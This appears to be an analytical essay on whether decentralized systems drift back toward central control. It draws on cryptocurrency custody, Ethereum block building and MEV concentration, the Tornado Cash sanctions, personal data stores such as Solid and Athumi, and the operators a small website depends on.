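Credible exit has so far protected the people who used it. Blacksky's members can set their own rules, and Eurosky's users no longer need Bluesky to store their posts. Bluesky says it wants to be easy to leave and has treated its remaining users well, but there is no evidence yet that it would treat them worse if leaving were harder.

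## Does holding the keys keep control with the owner? The record of cryptocurrency

Because Bluesky's servers hold the keys of nearly all its users, few of them could leave if the company objected. Cryptocurrency is a test of the opposite arrangement, in which an owner can keep the only copy of her key. But she still needs other people's computers to look up her balance and add a payment to the ledger.

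### What happens to a payment

A private key is a very large secret number. Wallet software uses it to calculate an address, which the owner can publish, and to sign payments from that address. Anyone can check that a signature matches an address, but producing a valid signature without the key is infeasible. The signature covers the amount and the recipient, so changing either makes the signature invalid.

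Suppose Alice keeps her own key and pays Ben one ether, the currency of Ethereum. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, and Wang and Van Cutsem (2025), in *Depermissioning Web3*, describe the operators that usually handle such a payment:

1. Alice's wallet signs the payment and sends it to a node provider, a company that keeps copies of the ledger and answers wallets' requests. The provider passes the payment on to a public pool of waiting transactions.
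2. Builders collect transactions from the public pool and from private channels. Each builder arranges them into a block and offers a fee to have that block accepted.
3. A relay checks the blocks. It tells a validator who built the best-paying one and what it pays, but not what is in it.
4. The validator, which Ethereum picks at random every twelve seconds, signs the block. The relay then releases the contents, and other validators check them.

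| Operator | What it can see | What it can delay or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Node provider | Alice's Internet address, her wallet address and whatever she looks up | Her requests and her payment |
| Builder | The payment, along with private transactions that others cannot see yet | Any transaction, and it also chooses their order |
| Relay | The whole block before the validator sees it | Any block |
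| Validator | The builder's name and the fee, until it has signed | Blocks from builders or relays it avoids |

None of these operators can take Alice's ether or send it to anyone but Ben. Each can refuse to handle her payment, but that stops her only if every other operator at the same step also refuses. Her key protects her ownership, but her ability to spend the ether depends on how many independent operators there are at each step.

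### Who holds the keys

Many owners never hold a key because they leave their coins with a custodian, either an exchange or a specialized storage company. The ledger shows how many coins each address has but not who holds its key, so analysts must infer which addresses belong to custodians. Most estimates for 2025 put two to three million of the almost 20 million existing bitcoins on exchanges. American exchange-traded funds, which let people invest in bitcoin through an ordinary brokerage account, held roughly 1.3 million more, and most of these funds used Coinbase as their custodian.

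Exchanges and funds together therefore held about a fifth of all bitcoins. Owners did not control all of the rest themselves, because some companies also keep their bitcoins with custodians and nobody can spend coins whose keys are lost. The share of owners who rely on a custodian could be much higher than a fifth, since a few early buyers hold very large numbers of coins.

Trading has not concentrated in a single exchange. Ju and colleagues measured how monthly trading divided among 38 exchanges and found that the entropy stayed between 2.24 and 3.48 bits, about what five to eleven exchanges with equal volume would produce. But trading volume is a poor guide to custody, since a fund can leave its coins with Coinbase for years without trading them.

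The collapse of FTX shows what a custodian's customers risk. In November 2022 customers of FTX, then one of the largest exchanges, rushed to withdraw their money, and the exchange could not pay them. FTX had secretly lent their deposits to a trading firm that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned, and about $8 billion was missing. In 2024 a court approved a plan to repay most customers the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the bankruptcy, plus interest. A bitcoin was worth less than $17,000 on that day and more than $60,000 when the court approved the plan, so someone who had left one bitcoin with FTX would get back enough to buy about a third of one.

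Someone who loses the only key to her cryptocurrency can't recover it. In 2013, James Howells, a computer engineer in Wales, lost a hard drive that held the key to about 8,000 bitcoins. He believes the drive is in a landfill, and in January 2025 a judge dismissed his lawsuit to make the local council let him look for it.

Nobody has reliable figures for how often each kind of loss happens. If an owner has a 1% chance each year of losing her key, she loses 1% of her savings a year on average. A custodian with a 2% chance of failing each year, whose customers would recover half their money, would produce the same average loss. People who often lose things may therefore be right to use a custodian. But a custodian's failure harms all of its customers at once, and they can do little to prevent it, whereas an owner can make a second copy of her key.

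She can also use a wallet that requires any two of three keys. If each key has a 5% chance of being lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least two is about 0.7%. A company could hold one of the keys without being able to spend her coins or stop her from spending them. This takes more effort than opening an account at an exchange, so the number of people who choose it would be a fair measure of how much effort people will make to keep control.

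### The companies between wallets and the ledger

Alice could avoid using a node provider by running her own Ethereum node, which takes about 2 terabytes of fast storage, according to Wang and Van Cutsem. Ethereum pays validators but pays nothing for answering requests from other people's wallets, so volunteers have little reason to serve many wallets. *Time Tells All* (2025), a study of how to unmask the users of node providers, notes that wallets typically rely on these services. Its examples include wallets for Bitcoin and Solana as well as Ethereum.

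Wang and Van Cutsem analyzed earlier recordings of web traffic and found 383 blockchain applications that contacted node providers directly. The most common providers were Infura, used by about 47.5% of the applications, Alchemy (31%) and Binance (12%). An application can use several providers, so these percentages can overlap and can't be used to calculate an HHI. They also give an application with ten users the same weight as one with a million. Together, Infura and Alchemy served at most 79% of the sample, somewhat less than the "almost all" of Marlinspike's experiment. But MetaMask, the most popular Ethereum wallet, uses Infura by default, and most people never change the setting.

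Consensys owns both MetaMask and Infura. It said in a privacy policy update that Infura collects a user's wallet address and IP address when she sends a transaction, but does not store her wallet address when she only checks her balance. This limit is company policy, and Consensys could change it.

Node providers have refused service. In March 2022, people in Venezuela found that MetaMask no longer worked. Their keys were still on their devices and their coins on the ledger, but the wallet could not reach their balances or the network. Gordon (2022), in *NFT marketplace OpenSea confirms it will block accounts hit by U.S. sanctions*, quotes Consensys's list of places where it applied American sanctions, which included Iran, Cuba and parts of Ukraine but not Venezuela. Vice reported that Infura said it had blocked Venezuelans by mistake. MetaMask directed blocked users to instructions for restoring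 their wallets elsewhere. They needed only their seed phrase to do this, a list of words from which another wallet can recreate the keys.

These users could leave Infura without its permission or help, but only if they had kept their seed phrases and could find another provider that would accept them.

Finding another provider could be harder when a law applies to several of them. On August 8, 2022, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that hides the link between a payment's sender and recipient. By the next day, both Infura and Alchemy had cut off its website, according to The Block's *Infura and Alchemy are now blocking access to Tornado Cash* (2022). These were the two largest providers, so switching from one to the other would not have helped.

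Wang and Van Cutsem propose paying nodes to serve wallets, and have built a prototype. A node would put down a deposit, and a wallet would send the node a tiny payment with each request. The wallet would check every answer against the ledger's digital fingerprints. If an answer was false, the wallet could send the proof to another node, and the first node would lose part of its deposit. Wallets would not have to register, so they could easily switch when a node refused them. If the system became popular, the cheapest nodes might attract most of the customers, much as large miners came to do most of the mining once Bitcoin paid for computing power.

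### Why Ethereum separated building from validating

Whoever arranges a block can profit from the order of its transactions, and this profit is now called maximal extractable value (MEV). Mancino and Sevim's *SoK: The Evolution of Maximal Extractable Value* traces concern about MEV to a trader's warning on Reddit in August 2014, a year before Ethereum launched.

Suppose an automated exchange has a pool of 100 ether and 100,000 tokens worth a dollar each. It sets prices so that the two amounts multiplied together always equal 10 million, and for simplicity it charges no fees. If Alice pays in 10,000 tokens, the pool has 110,000 tokens and must keep 90.91 ether, so she gets 9.09 ether.

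Suppose someone sees Alice's order waiting and buys first, also with 10,000 tokens. He gets the 9.09 ether, and Alice gets only 7.58 because his purchase raised the price. He then sells his ether back to the pool for about 11,800 tokens, a profit of roughly 1,800. This is called a sandwich attack. Alice's key doesn't protect her, because she signed the trade herself. She can set a minimum she will accept, but the attacker can still take anything above it.

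Mizrach and Yoshida (2025), in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*, found more than one sandwich attack for every two blocks. They estimated that users would have to pay nearly $7.2 million a month in total to be sure of staying in the first quarter of a block.

Finding such opportunities takes fast computers and skilled programmers, which cost about the same for a validator with a few coins as for one with millions. If every validator had to find its own, large validators would earn more per coin and could use the profits to grow, as Rosenthal argued large miners would. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin proposed preventing this by having specialized builders arrange the blocks and bid for validators to accept them. A small validator would receive the same bids as a large one and could take the highest without any special skill.

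Validators could start doing this in September 2022, when they replaced miners on Ethereum in a change known as the merge. They used MEV-Boost, an optional program from the company Flashbots. By December 2022, outside builders were producing more than 90% of blocks. Validators received 72% of the extracted value in early 2023, according to an estimate that Mizrach and Yoshida quote.

The separation may have helped keep validators dispersed. Mizrach and Yoshida report an HHI of 1,245 for miners in the month before the merge and 1,009 for the ten largest validators in the month after, a fall of 19%. (Their introduction instead describes this change as a slight rise, which contradicts these figures.) One month is too short to show whether small validators survive. The merge also changed who could take part, so we cannot attribute the fall to the separation alone.

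### How building became concentrated

Between January 2024 and April 2025, three builders produced 85.9% of Ethereum's blocks. Mizrach and Yoshida calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, of 3,186. The two largest builders produced about 44% and 34% of the blocks, and their shares account for more than 3,000 of those points.

This is over three times the validators' 1,009, but the two figures measure concentration in different jobs. Miners used to do both jobs, so their 1,245 is a better baseline. Compared with that, validating became slightly less concentrated, while control over the order of transactions became much more concentrated.

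The builder market became this concentrated in about two years. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, report that no builder had more than 20% of the market in late 2022. By September 2024, two builders, Titan and Beaverbuild, together had 87.7%. Even with equal shares for the two, the HHI would have been at least 3,845.

Builders first competed on speed and programming. One company, bloXroute, used its fast network to gain an early lead, but its share fell below 5% in early 2023. Better algorithms gave no one a lasting lead either, because blocks are public and competitors can study and copy what works. From October 2023 the main advantage was exclusive order flow, transactions that reach only one builder.

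*Boost+* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Banana Gun, a service for trading newly created tokens. It bundles its customers' trades and sends them only to Titan. Suppose the public transactions are worth 1 ether to whoever builds the next block, and Titan's exclusive trades are worth another 0.1. Titan's competitors cannot bid more than 1 ether without losing money. Titan can bid 1.01, win and keep 0.09, so a 10% advantage in the value of a block is enough to win every time.

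Builders that win more blocks also attract more exclusive trades. A transaction sent only to a builder that wins 40% of blocks waits about 30 seconds on average. With a builder that wins 5%, it waits four minutes, and by then the opportunity has probably gone. New builders therefore need exclusive trades to win blocks, but traders won't send them any until they are already winning. In the earlier model of newcomers choosing between servers, this corresponds to a g above 1, where the leader tends to take over.

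Wu, Thiery and colleagues (2024), in *From Competition to Centralization*, tested the effects of speed and access to private transactions separately by simulating auctions among ten builders. Each builder chose how much of the value of its private transactions to offer the validator. When all ten had similar speed and access, they won about equally often. Making five of them moderately faster did not concentrate the market, though it reduced what validators earned. But when five had better access, those five dominated and could do so while offering validators a smaller share of the value. The simulation treated each auction separately and left out how winning attracts more private transactions, so it probably understates how far access can concentrate the market.

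Zhang, Liu and colleagues examined real transactions from September 2023 to August 2025 and identified 75 sources of exclusive order flow, which supplied about 71% of builders' revenue from trading. However, some small builders with exclusive trades never grew. From October 2024, the daily shares of Titan and Beaverbuild stopped rising and falling with their exclusive revenue, and the researchers infer that these leaders no longer needed it to keep their position. This inference is weak because a builder with a steady supply of exclusive trades would show little day-to-day correlation and might still lose its lead without them.

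They conclude that separating the jobs made concentration among builders inevitable, because a builder that sees more transactions can make better blocks at little extra cost, and the second-highest bidder earns nothing. This explanation fits what happened, but it comes from one market, and in the simulation builders with equal access stayed equal. A safer conclusion is that concentration is likely when builders can make exclusive deals.

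### Builders in 2026

Some of the largest participants have tried sharing transactions instead. Flashbots, Beaverbuild and another company, Nethermind, set up BuilderNet, whose members pool their transactions inside a protected part of a computer's processor that is meant to keep even the computer's operator from reading them. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues, BuilderNet produced 25.5% of blocks by January 2026. It had mostly absorbed Beaverbuild's business, and they considered the market as concentrated in December 2025 as it had been before. If BuilderNet counts as one operator, its share alone adds 650 to the HHI. That count is debatable because several organizations run BuilderNet, though they no longer bid against each other.

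Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose going further by having builders submit their algorithms to a shared protected system, which would run all of them on the same transactions and choose the best block. Builders would then compete on programming again, and in many cases traders would gain nothing from exclusive deals. In a comparison with several existing algorithms, the researchers' own basic one produced the most valuable block 53.2% of the time. But everyone would depend on the protected hardware, and validators would have to choose to use the system.

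Meanwhile, Ethereum's developers are writing the separation of builders and validators into the protocol. The upgrade, described in Chowdhary's *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (2026), would let validators and builders trade without trusting a relay. As of late November 2026, the developers planned to activate it on a test network on December 15 and had not set a date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). The upgrade would take power away from relays, but traders could still send their transactions to a single builder, so there is little reason to expect it to spread building among more builders.

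### Whether builders can stop a payment

Alice can pay as long as at least one block builder accepts her payment. If the builders that accept it produce a fraction c of blocks, it will wait 12/c seconds on average. The average wait is 24 seconds if they produce half of blocks and two minutes if they produce 10%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that outside builders produced over 92.5% of blocks in December 2025, so validators assembled at most 7.5% themselves. If every outside builder refused Alice's payment but all of those validators accepted it, she would wait at least 160 seconds on average.

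The sanctions on Tornado Cash tested this. In a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Brownworth and colleagues followed twelve builders that produced about 79% of blocks. They expected fewer blocks with Tornado Cash transactions if the builders were refusing them together, but the share of such blocks generally rose over time. Earlier research had found delays of only seconds for these transactions.

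In August 2023 a court upheld the sanctions, and some large builders then began to exclude these transactions. Two builders were left producing more than half of the blocks that still included them. Brownworth and colleagues call this fragile. If both had stopped, the average wait would have more than doubled, which is an inconvenience and not a ban. The greater danger was that the same legal pressure would reach the remaining builders too. (The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.)

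Some validators also refused Tornado Cash transactions. Validators cannot see inside a block before they sign it, so these accepted blocks only from builders that always excluded such transactions. The validators that included them did not do so for the money, since their blocks tended to pay lower fees. Brownworth and colleagues attribute this choice to principle, though some operators may have thought the sanctions did not apply to them.

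The sanctions did far more to reduce demand. Weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307, although the program kept running and builders kept including its transactions. Its main websites had gone offline, some exchanges had begun to block its addresses, and many users probably also feared breaking the law. A government may therefore be able to discourage a kind of payment without controlling the ledger.

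Ethereum's builders only partly fit the claim that decentralized systems recentralize. A dispersed layer became concentrated within two years, but users keep their identity, data and contacts when a different builder handles their transactions. Most users do not choose a builder, so they cannot punish a bad one by leaving. Validators can, and each is free to assemble its own blocks instead, though it earns less by doing so.

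### The evidence that most layers have dispersed

The study by Ju and colleagues of seven blockchains is still the best evidence against the claim. The table shows their entropy measurements by layer.

| Layer | What they divided among operators | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Block production | Blocks or rewards per miner or validator | Dispersed on most blockchains, but Bitcoin has become more concentrated since late 2021 |
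| Software | Changes to the code per developer | Dispersed at first, then became more concentrated from mid-2020 on Bitcoin and from 2022 on the others |
| Exchanges | Monthly trading volume | No lasting trend |
| Financial programs on blockchains | Money deposited in each program | Dispersed from 2018, then leveled off in late 2021 |
| NFT marketplaces | Daily sales | Nearly a monopoly before 2022, then dispersed, then became more concentrated again |

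Entropy did not fall in most of these layers, though a general tendency to recentralize should have lowered it. The recent reversals matter, but they followed years of decentralization.

Some of the early dispersal would have happened in any growing system, however, because a new blockchain has few miners or developers and control almost inevitably spreads as more people join. The claim that decentralized systems recentralize concerns what happens after that, so the later reversals in mining and software are more relevant than the early dispersal. For Bitcoin's first year or two, Ju and colleagues also had to put many miners they could not identify into a single "unknown" group. They acknowledge that this makes early Bitcoin look more concentrated than it was, so it exaggerates the dispersal that followed.

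Entropy can also rise because of a central decision. On BNB Chain and Ronin, which restrict who may validate, it rose in steps, probably because whoever was in charge added validators. More validators do not always mean more independence. In March 2022 a hacker took over five of Ronin's validators through a single weakness and stole over $625 million.

The study did not try to detect hidden common owners, who can distort the trend as well as the level. If ten companies each produce a tenth of the blocks, the entropy is 3.3 bits when each company uses one address and almost 10 bits when each spreads its work evenly over a hundred. If companies open more addresses as they grow, entropy will rise even if control does not spread. Ju and colleagues treated mining pools as single operators in most cases, which reduces the problem for Bitcoin.

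Their results also depend on which layers they measured. For Ethereum after the merge, they counted validators, which they identified by tracing each builder's payment to its recipient. This was the right method for block validation, but it leaves out the builders. The data could therefore show validators becoming more dispersed during the same months that two builders took over the arrangement of blocks.

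BNB Chain shows the same contrast. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) found more than 35 builders there, but they belonged to only nine brands, and one brand, 48Club, had 46.57% of the market. That share alone adds 2,169 to the HHI, enough to make block building highly concentrated by the Justice Department's standard. Over time, validators have become less concentrated, as measured by entropy.

NFT marketplaces are the clearest case of an operator losing control because owners held their own keys. Before 2022 the average entropy was 0.29 bits, close to a monopoly for OpenSea. A competitor, Blur, launched a test version in May 2022, and entropy peaked at 2.35 bits when Blur and OpenSea had roughly equal sales. Owners kept their tokens in their own wallets, so they could sell on Blur without needing OpenSea to release them. This probably made it easier for Blur to catch up, but the market did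 not stay dispersed for long.

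## Do people want to manage their own data? The record of personal data stores

Personal data are harder to control than coins, even for someone who holds every key. After Alice pays Ben one ether, the ledger prevents her from spending it again. But if she lets him read her medical records, he can keep a copy that she can't take back.

Companies and researchers have been trying to build personal data stores since the late 1990s, but few people have ever used one. Perhaps most people don't want to manage their own data. But developers may also have had no reason to get data from a store when their applications could collect it directly, or the stores may never have been good enough for us to learn from their low use what people want.

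### A month of step counts

Suppose Alice's fitness band sends her daily step counts to her store, and a health app wants to read them. Janssen, Cobbe and colleagues, in *Decentralized data processing*, a 2020 article on data protection law, describe how stores generally handle such a request:

1. The app's developer lists the data the app will read, what it will do with them and what it will send out of the store.
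2. Alice agrees, but limits the app to her step counts for June.
3. The store's software checks each request against the list and her limits, and keeps a log for her.
4. On July 1 she withdraws her permission, and the software rejects the app's next request.

The store can stop the app from reading her heart rate or her July step counts, but it can't delete the 30 daily step counts the developer copied in June. If the developer sells those counts to an insurer, her log will show only that the app read them.

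Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, now promotes a standard for personal data stores called Solid. He and several colleagues took questions about it in July 2026, and their written answers appear in EDM Association's *One copy of the truth* (2026). They concede that "there is no technical prevention of copying" and rely on contracts instead. Suppose a user named Alice shares her step counts with a developer. The developer could promise to delete them after six months, and Alice could sue if it didn't. But she would first have to find out that the developer had kept them, and few people would go to court over step counts.

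Some stores offer stronger protection by running the app's calculation themselves. If the app needs only Alice's average for June, the developer receives one number instead of 30 daily ones and can't tell which days she spent in bed. This works only for apps that don't need the raw data.

### The case against personal data stores in 2012

By 2012, enough projects had failed for Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues to look for common causes. Their paper, *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures* (2012), sorts the projects into four families.

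| | Shopping, health and other services | Social networking |
|---|---|---|
| The user runs it | Personal data stores, and software that negotiates with companies for the user | Distributed networks, which connect users' own devices |
| Someone else runs it | Infomediaries | Federated networks |

Infomediaries were companies that would hold people's data and negotiate its use with businesses. They attracted great excitement around 1999, but nearly all failed within five years. A decade after one of them, Lumeria, set out its plans in a white paper, Mydex, a British company that offers personal data stores, published one that repeated much of it. Narayanan and colleagues thought the new projects were ignoring the lessons of the old ones.

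They gave technical, economic and cognitive reasons for the failures, and thought that no single reason was decisive.

Some of the reasons are technical. Tasks such as search and fraud detection are difficult when nobody has all the data in one place. A system that spreads data across many machines must either give answers that may be out of date or give none when some of those machines lose contact. Programs from different developers also have to agree on many details, even what formatting a short post may contain.

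Economies of scale are one economic reason, and historical accident is another, since most of these services began as centralized businesses and stayed that way. Infomediaries also had a problem called unraveling. Suppose an insurer has to go through an infomediary to learn about its customers. The fittest customers could send it their step counts directly in return for a discount. The insurer might then assume everyone else was less fit, which would give the next fittest a reason to do the same, until hardly anyone used the infomediary. Businesses could also bypass it. But Narayanan and colleagues admit they can't fully explain why go-betweens such as employment agents survive in other markets.

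The cognitive reasons are that people have to install software, that more control means more decisions, that amateurs make security mistakes, and that most people can't check a promise based on cryptography.

Narayanan and colleagues also consider what complete control would require. If Alice rents a server from Amazon, Amazon will hand over her data when a court orders it to. If she keeps the server at home, she needs a machine that is always on, backups, hardware without hidden weaknesses, and software that someone has audited. Automatic updates become a problem because someone has to audit each one first. Even then, she can't control what the health app's developer does with her step counts. They conclude that absolute control is impossible, and that control is probably the wrong way to think about privacy. They prefer to ask whether information flows as people in a given setting expect.

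They made seven recommendations to developers:

- make sure that somebody has a financial reason to play each role in the system
- check that people really want the features
- use law and social rules as well as technology
- offer people something besides privacy, which rarely decides what they choose
- work to make products compatible, since publishing a standard is not enough
- start with a few features instead of trying to copy Facebook
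- support regulation that helps decentralized systems compete

They thought that neglect of the first had perhaps been the most common reason for failure.

### Faults that centralized services share

Several researchers replied by email that summer. Sonja Buchegger's reply is the sharper one in Acar and Buchegger's contributions to *Appendix to ‘Unlikely Outcomes’*. She marked item after item on the paper's list as "not specific to decentralized systems". She argued that people installed Skype and Spotify without difficulty, and that good default settings reduce the number of decisions. Users can't verify a centralized company's privacy promises either, and a company can misuse data that a person has shared with it directly. A security mistake in a decentralized system would probably expose one person, while a breach at a large company can expose millions.

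A fault that both kinds of system share can't by itself explain why one kind succeeded and the other failed, so Buchegger's reply makes several of the cognitive reasons less convincing. Those reasons still have some weight, because people may install a program to get music but not bother to install one for privacy. She also agreed that automatic updates are harder without a central operator, and that many of the other difficulties were real.

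Gunes Acar blamed the poor compatibility between networks on incentives, because commercial social networks make more money when their users can't leave. He added that adoption depends on investment and marketing as well as design, and that some of the systems were never meant for a large audience. Benjamin Greschbach pointed out that a network could leave search to a central company and decentralize everything else, so a problem with one layer doesn't have to determine the whole design.

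George Danezis, then at Microsoft, agreed that the systems had failed but offered a simpler explanation. Some had social aims that few people shared. Infomediaries treated personal data as goods to sell, but he thought most people connect privacy with identity and intimacy. The newer projects had better aims, but their developers lacked the components to build them.

His example was an app that tells your friends when you are in the pub. He could build it in about two days with rented servers and storage. To build a decentralized version, he would have to keep each user's laptop and phone in sync, get them to connect through home routers, and write much of the program several times in different languages. Somebody else would then have to install and run the server. He wanted engineers to build the missing parts, such as storage that encrypts data and copies it between a person's devices,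 so that the decentralized version would also take a couple of days.

### Who is legally responsible for a store

In European data protection law, most duties fall on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A processor acts on the controller's instructions and has fewer duties. Janssen and colleagues compared what three British projects had said about their roles and found that none accepted being the controller of the data people kept in their stores. Dataswift's terms made users the controllers of their own data, Mydex considered app developers responsible, and Databox's designers considered it a processor.

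Dataswift and Mydex said that they could not see users' data. According to Janssen and colleagues, this does not excuse them from responsibility for it. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2018 that a community of Jehovah's Witnesses could be jointly responsible for notes its preachers took on people's doorsteps, even if it never had access to them. The community organized and encouraged the preaching for its own purposes, and the court held that this was enough.

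Janssen and colleagues applied this and similar rulings to three imaginary platforms:

- The first hosts stores in the cloud and charges developers for each transfer of data. It earns more when apps process more data, so it shares responsibility with the developers.
- The second supplies a box for the home and takes part of what developers charge for their apps. It also shares responsibility.
- The third gives away software for people to run on their own machines. It is probably not responsible, which leaves only the developer.

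A platform is not responsible for what happens to data after they leave the store. Alice could hold the first platform responsible for how the health app obtained her step counts, but she could hold only the developer responsible for selling them.

Janssen and colleagues reject the idea that users are the controllers of their own data, because users would then have nobody to enforce their rights against. Their analysis implies that people who run their own stores would lose some legal protection, since fewer companies would have legal duties to them, although they would also depend on fewer operators.

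### What consent leaves unchanged

*Personal information management systems* (Janssen, Cobbe and Singh, 2020) argues that a personal data store can work exactly as intended and still leave companies with most of the power. Users have to decide what to allow, but they can't know what a developer will infer from their data or whom it will share the data with. A store may also hold data about the user's visitors, who haven't agreed to this.

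The larger imbalance between the developer and each user comes from the number of users. Suppose a million people let the app calculate averages inside their stores. The developer can learn how activity varies among them without copying anyone's daily counts, while each person can examine only her own data. If Alice refuses, the developer loses a millionth of its sample and has little reason to offer her better terms. Janssen and colleagues conclude that "decentralising processing does not necessarily imply decentralising power". They also note that several platforms tell businesses that people who feel in control will share more.

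The article argues from incentives and does not measure how people or companies behave. It also mentions a possible remedy, in which civil society groups write settings that many people can adopt. If 100,000 people used the same settings, a developer who ignored those settings would lose all 100,000 users at once. These people would have more power and less to manage, but they would be relying on the group's judgment instead of their own.

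### Solid from 2014 to 2026

Berners-Lee created Solid at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014, according to the W3C Solid Community Group. Solid is an open standard, so any company can host data stores, called pods, and anyone with the skill can run their own. He co-founded Inrupt to build a business on Solid. Inrupt launched in 2018, according to DIGIT.

Inrupt released a version of Solid for large organizations in 2020. ITPro's *Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee launches Solid privacy platform for enterprises* names the BBC, Britain's National Health Service and NatWest Bank as early adopters. Fortune (2020) quotes a prediction that developers would benefit from "the widespread adoption of reliable Solid pods".

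Six years later, most services that host Solid stores are still experimental, according to Berners-Lee and his colleagues. One questioner at their webinar had signed up for a store in 2018 and lost access in 2020, when the host suddenly shut down. Berners-Lee's group replied that the free services of 2018 were only for developers. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit that Berners-Lee co-founded, took charge of Solid in October 2024 and now runs one of the experimental services.

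There is little public data on how many people use Solid. The Open Data Institute's *Announcing the Solid Symposium 2026* lists a Belgian health platform, an American clinic, and pilots with the BBC, NatWest and Visa, but gives no user numbers.

The most ambitious public project is in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The regional government put €20 million into Athumi, a public company that was supposed to break even by 2026, according to the trade magazine Computable. Athumi built its stores with software from Inrupt. Belga News Agency's *Flemish government launches data company Athumi* reports that Athumi would supply the technology and itsme, an app Belgians already used to prove their identity, would offer the stores to citizens. In one pilot, job seekers could keep their diplomas in a store for the employment agency Randstad to check.

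Athumi's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024), lists 5,332 connected companies and 913,000 data transactions. These figures come from four platforms that serve businesses in fields such as real estate and health care, so they don't show how many citizens had or used a personal data store.

### Who hosts the stores

Solid lets people host their own data, but Berners-Lee and his colleagues expect most people to have a company they trust, such as a bank, host it for them. Cloud hosting was already by far the most common arrangement for personal data stores in 2020. Dataswift, for example, kept its users' stores on Amazon's servers.

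In what the Solid team calls a managed ecosystem, the host decides which apps can connect to people's data stores. Inrupt has built such systems for its business customers. This may be sensible for medical records, since it protects people from fraudulent apps, but Alice couldn't connect a new health app until her host approved it. The team hopes that independent certificates will eventually replace each host's list of approved apps. Whoever issues the certificates would then decide which apps can connect.

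Inrupt now sells Solid largely to organizations. Inrupt (2026) describes a conference session on how organizations can reshape their relationship with customer data. In its webinar answers, Inrupt assures companies that they can adopt Solid without "giving up" their data, and promises them a fuller view of their customers. A bank could therefore keep its own records about Alice and also host her personal data store.

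The history of personal data stores is better evidence about whether people take control of their data when someone offers it than about recentralization. The stores never spread among many independent hosts with large numbers of users, so they did not recentralize in the strict sense.

### Why so few people have a store

*SOLIDMonitor* (Maes, Bourgeus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,500 people in Flanders in July and August 2024. After reading a short description of personal data stores, seven in ten liked the idea, and half could see themselves using one. Particular uses were less popular. About a third of the people asked about uses involving media and transport found them convincing, as did about a quarter of those asked about an AI assistant. Interest had not grown since earlier editions of the survey.

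These answers suggest that people like control in general but want it less when they have to imagine using it for something, so they probably don't simply reject personal data stores. Even a quarter may overestimate demand, since saying yes in an online survey takes little effort. But most respondents had probably never seen a store that worked well. About 65% trusted the Flemish government to provide one, so many of them may want control over who sees their data without wanting to run anything themselves.

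There is stronger evidence that applications had no reason to request data from personal stores. David Rosenthal's *Irina Bolychevsky on Solid* (2018) discusses the objections of Bolychevsky, who founded a group that campaigns for a decentralized web. She pointed out that the most valuable data about a person usually come from somebody else. A mortgage broker wants proof of Alice's income, not just her word, and Airbnb wants the ratings other people gave her. Companies that already collect such data would need an incentive or a law to make them stop. Rosenthal added that even if Alice's store held a copy of her purchase records, Amazon would still have the originals, and anyone who wanted reliable data would ask Amazon.

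He is probably right about purchases, but less so about documents that people have to show repeatedly. If Alice's university signs a digital diploma, she can show it to ten employers from her store without the university having to learn where she applied. The Randstad pilot was therefore a sensible choice, but the use is narrow because most people rarely need to show a diploma.

European law gives people a right to obtain much of their data from companies and take it elsewhere. But companies don't have to use a common format, and Janssen and colleagues found that filling a personal data store this way would often be impractical. So Alice's store might have little in it, which gives developers even less reason to build apps for it.

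The products were also poor. If someone signs up for an experimental service and loses her data two years later, that doesn't show that she dislikes managing data. But the lack of incentives probably explains much of the poor quality too, since investors and developers have little reason to improve a store that few applications will pay to use. Poor tools alone seem a less complete explanation, because Inrupt had money, a famous founder and large organizations willing to run trials, yet most hosting was still experimental eight years after the company launched.

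The best explanation is therefore that application developers had no reason to request data from personal stores, so the stores never became good enough to test what people want. The record can't rule out that most people would ignore even a good store. A fair test would need a reliable store that someone else hosts, and banks and employers that have to accept data from it. If hardly anyone used it after a few years, the better explanation would be that people don't want to manage their data. Flanders has come closest to this test, but it relied on companies to join voluntarily because they saw a benefit.

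Charlie, a personal AI agent built on Solid, is Inrupt's current attempt to give people a reason to use personal data stores. Ordinary apps need particular kinds of data, and people won't fill a store until there are apps that use it. According to the webinar answers, a conversational AI can use almost anything it finds in a store, and each conversation adds more data. That might get people to start using stores, although any company that runs the agent's model could copy what the agent reads.

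## Does an open standard keep the services built on it open? The record of the web and email

Personal data stores never attracted enough users to show what happens when an open standard succeeds. The web and email did succeed, and their protocols are still public, so anyone can set up a website or mail server without asking permission. If an open protocol were enough to keep control dispersed, control of the web and email should have stayed dispersed.

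### What one small website depends on

Suppose Alice owns a bakery and has a website under her own domain name. When Ben opens it, several operators are usually involved:

1. His browser looks up her name. The registry, which runs the name's ending (such as .com or .de), points to her name server, and the name server supplies a network address.
2. The address often belongs to a delivery network, a company that sits between a website and its visitors. It blocks attacks and keeps copies of pages close to readers.
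3. Ben's browser checks the website's certificate, which confirms that he has reached the real owner of the name. A certificate authority signs it, and the browser accepts it only if the browser's maker trusts that authority.
4. The delivery network gets anything it has no copy of from Alice's host, the company whose machines store her website.

| Operator | What it can do to Alice | How she can replace it |
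|---|---|---|
| Registry | Suspend her name | Only by taking a new name, which her customers have to learn |
| Name server | Send her visitors to the wrong place | By changing a setting where she bought the name |
| Delivery network | Read or alter pages on their way to visitors, or drop her | By hiring another, or going without |
| Certificate authority | Refuse or cancel her certificate | By getting one elsewhere, often free and within minutes |
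| Host | Change or delete her pages | By moving a copy of her files |
| Browser maker | Warn her visitors away | She can't, because Ben chooses the browser |

Alice is in a better position than most Bluesky users, since she has her own name and can keep her own files.

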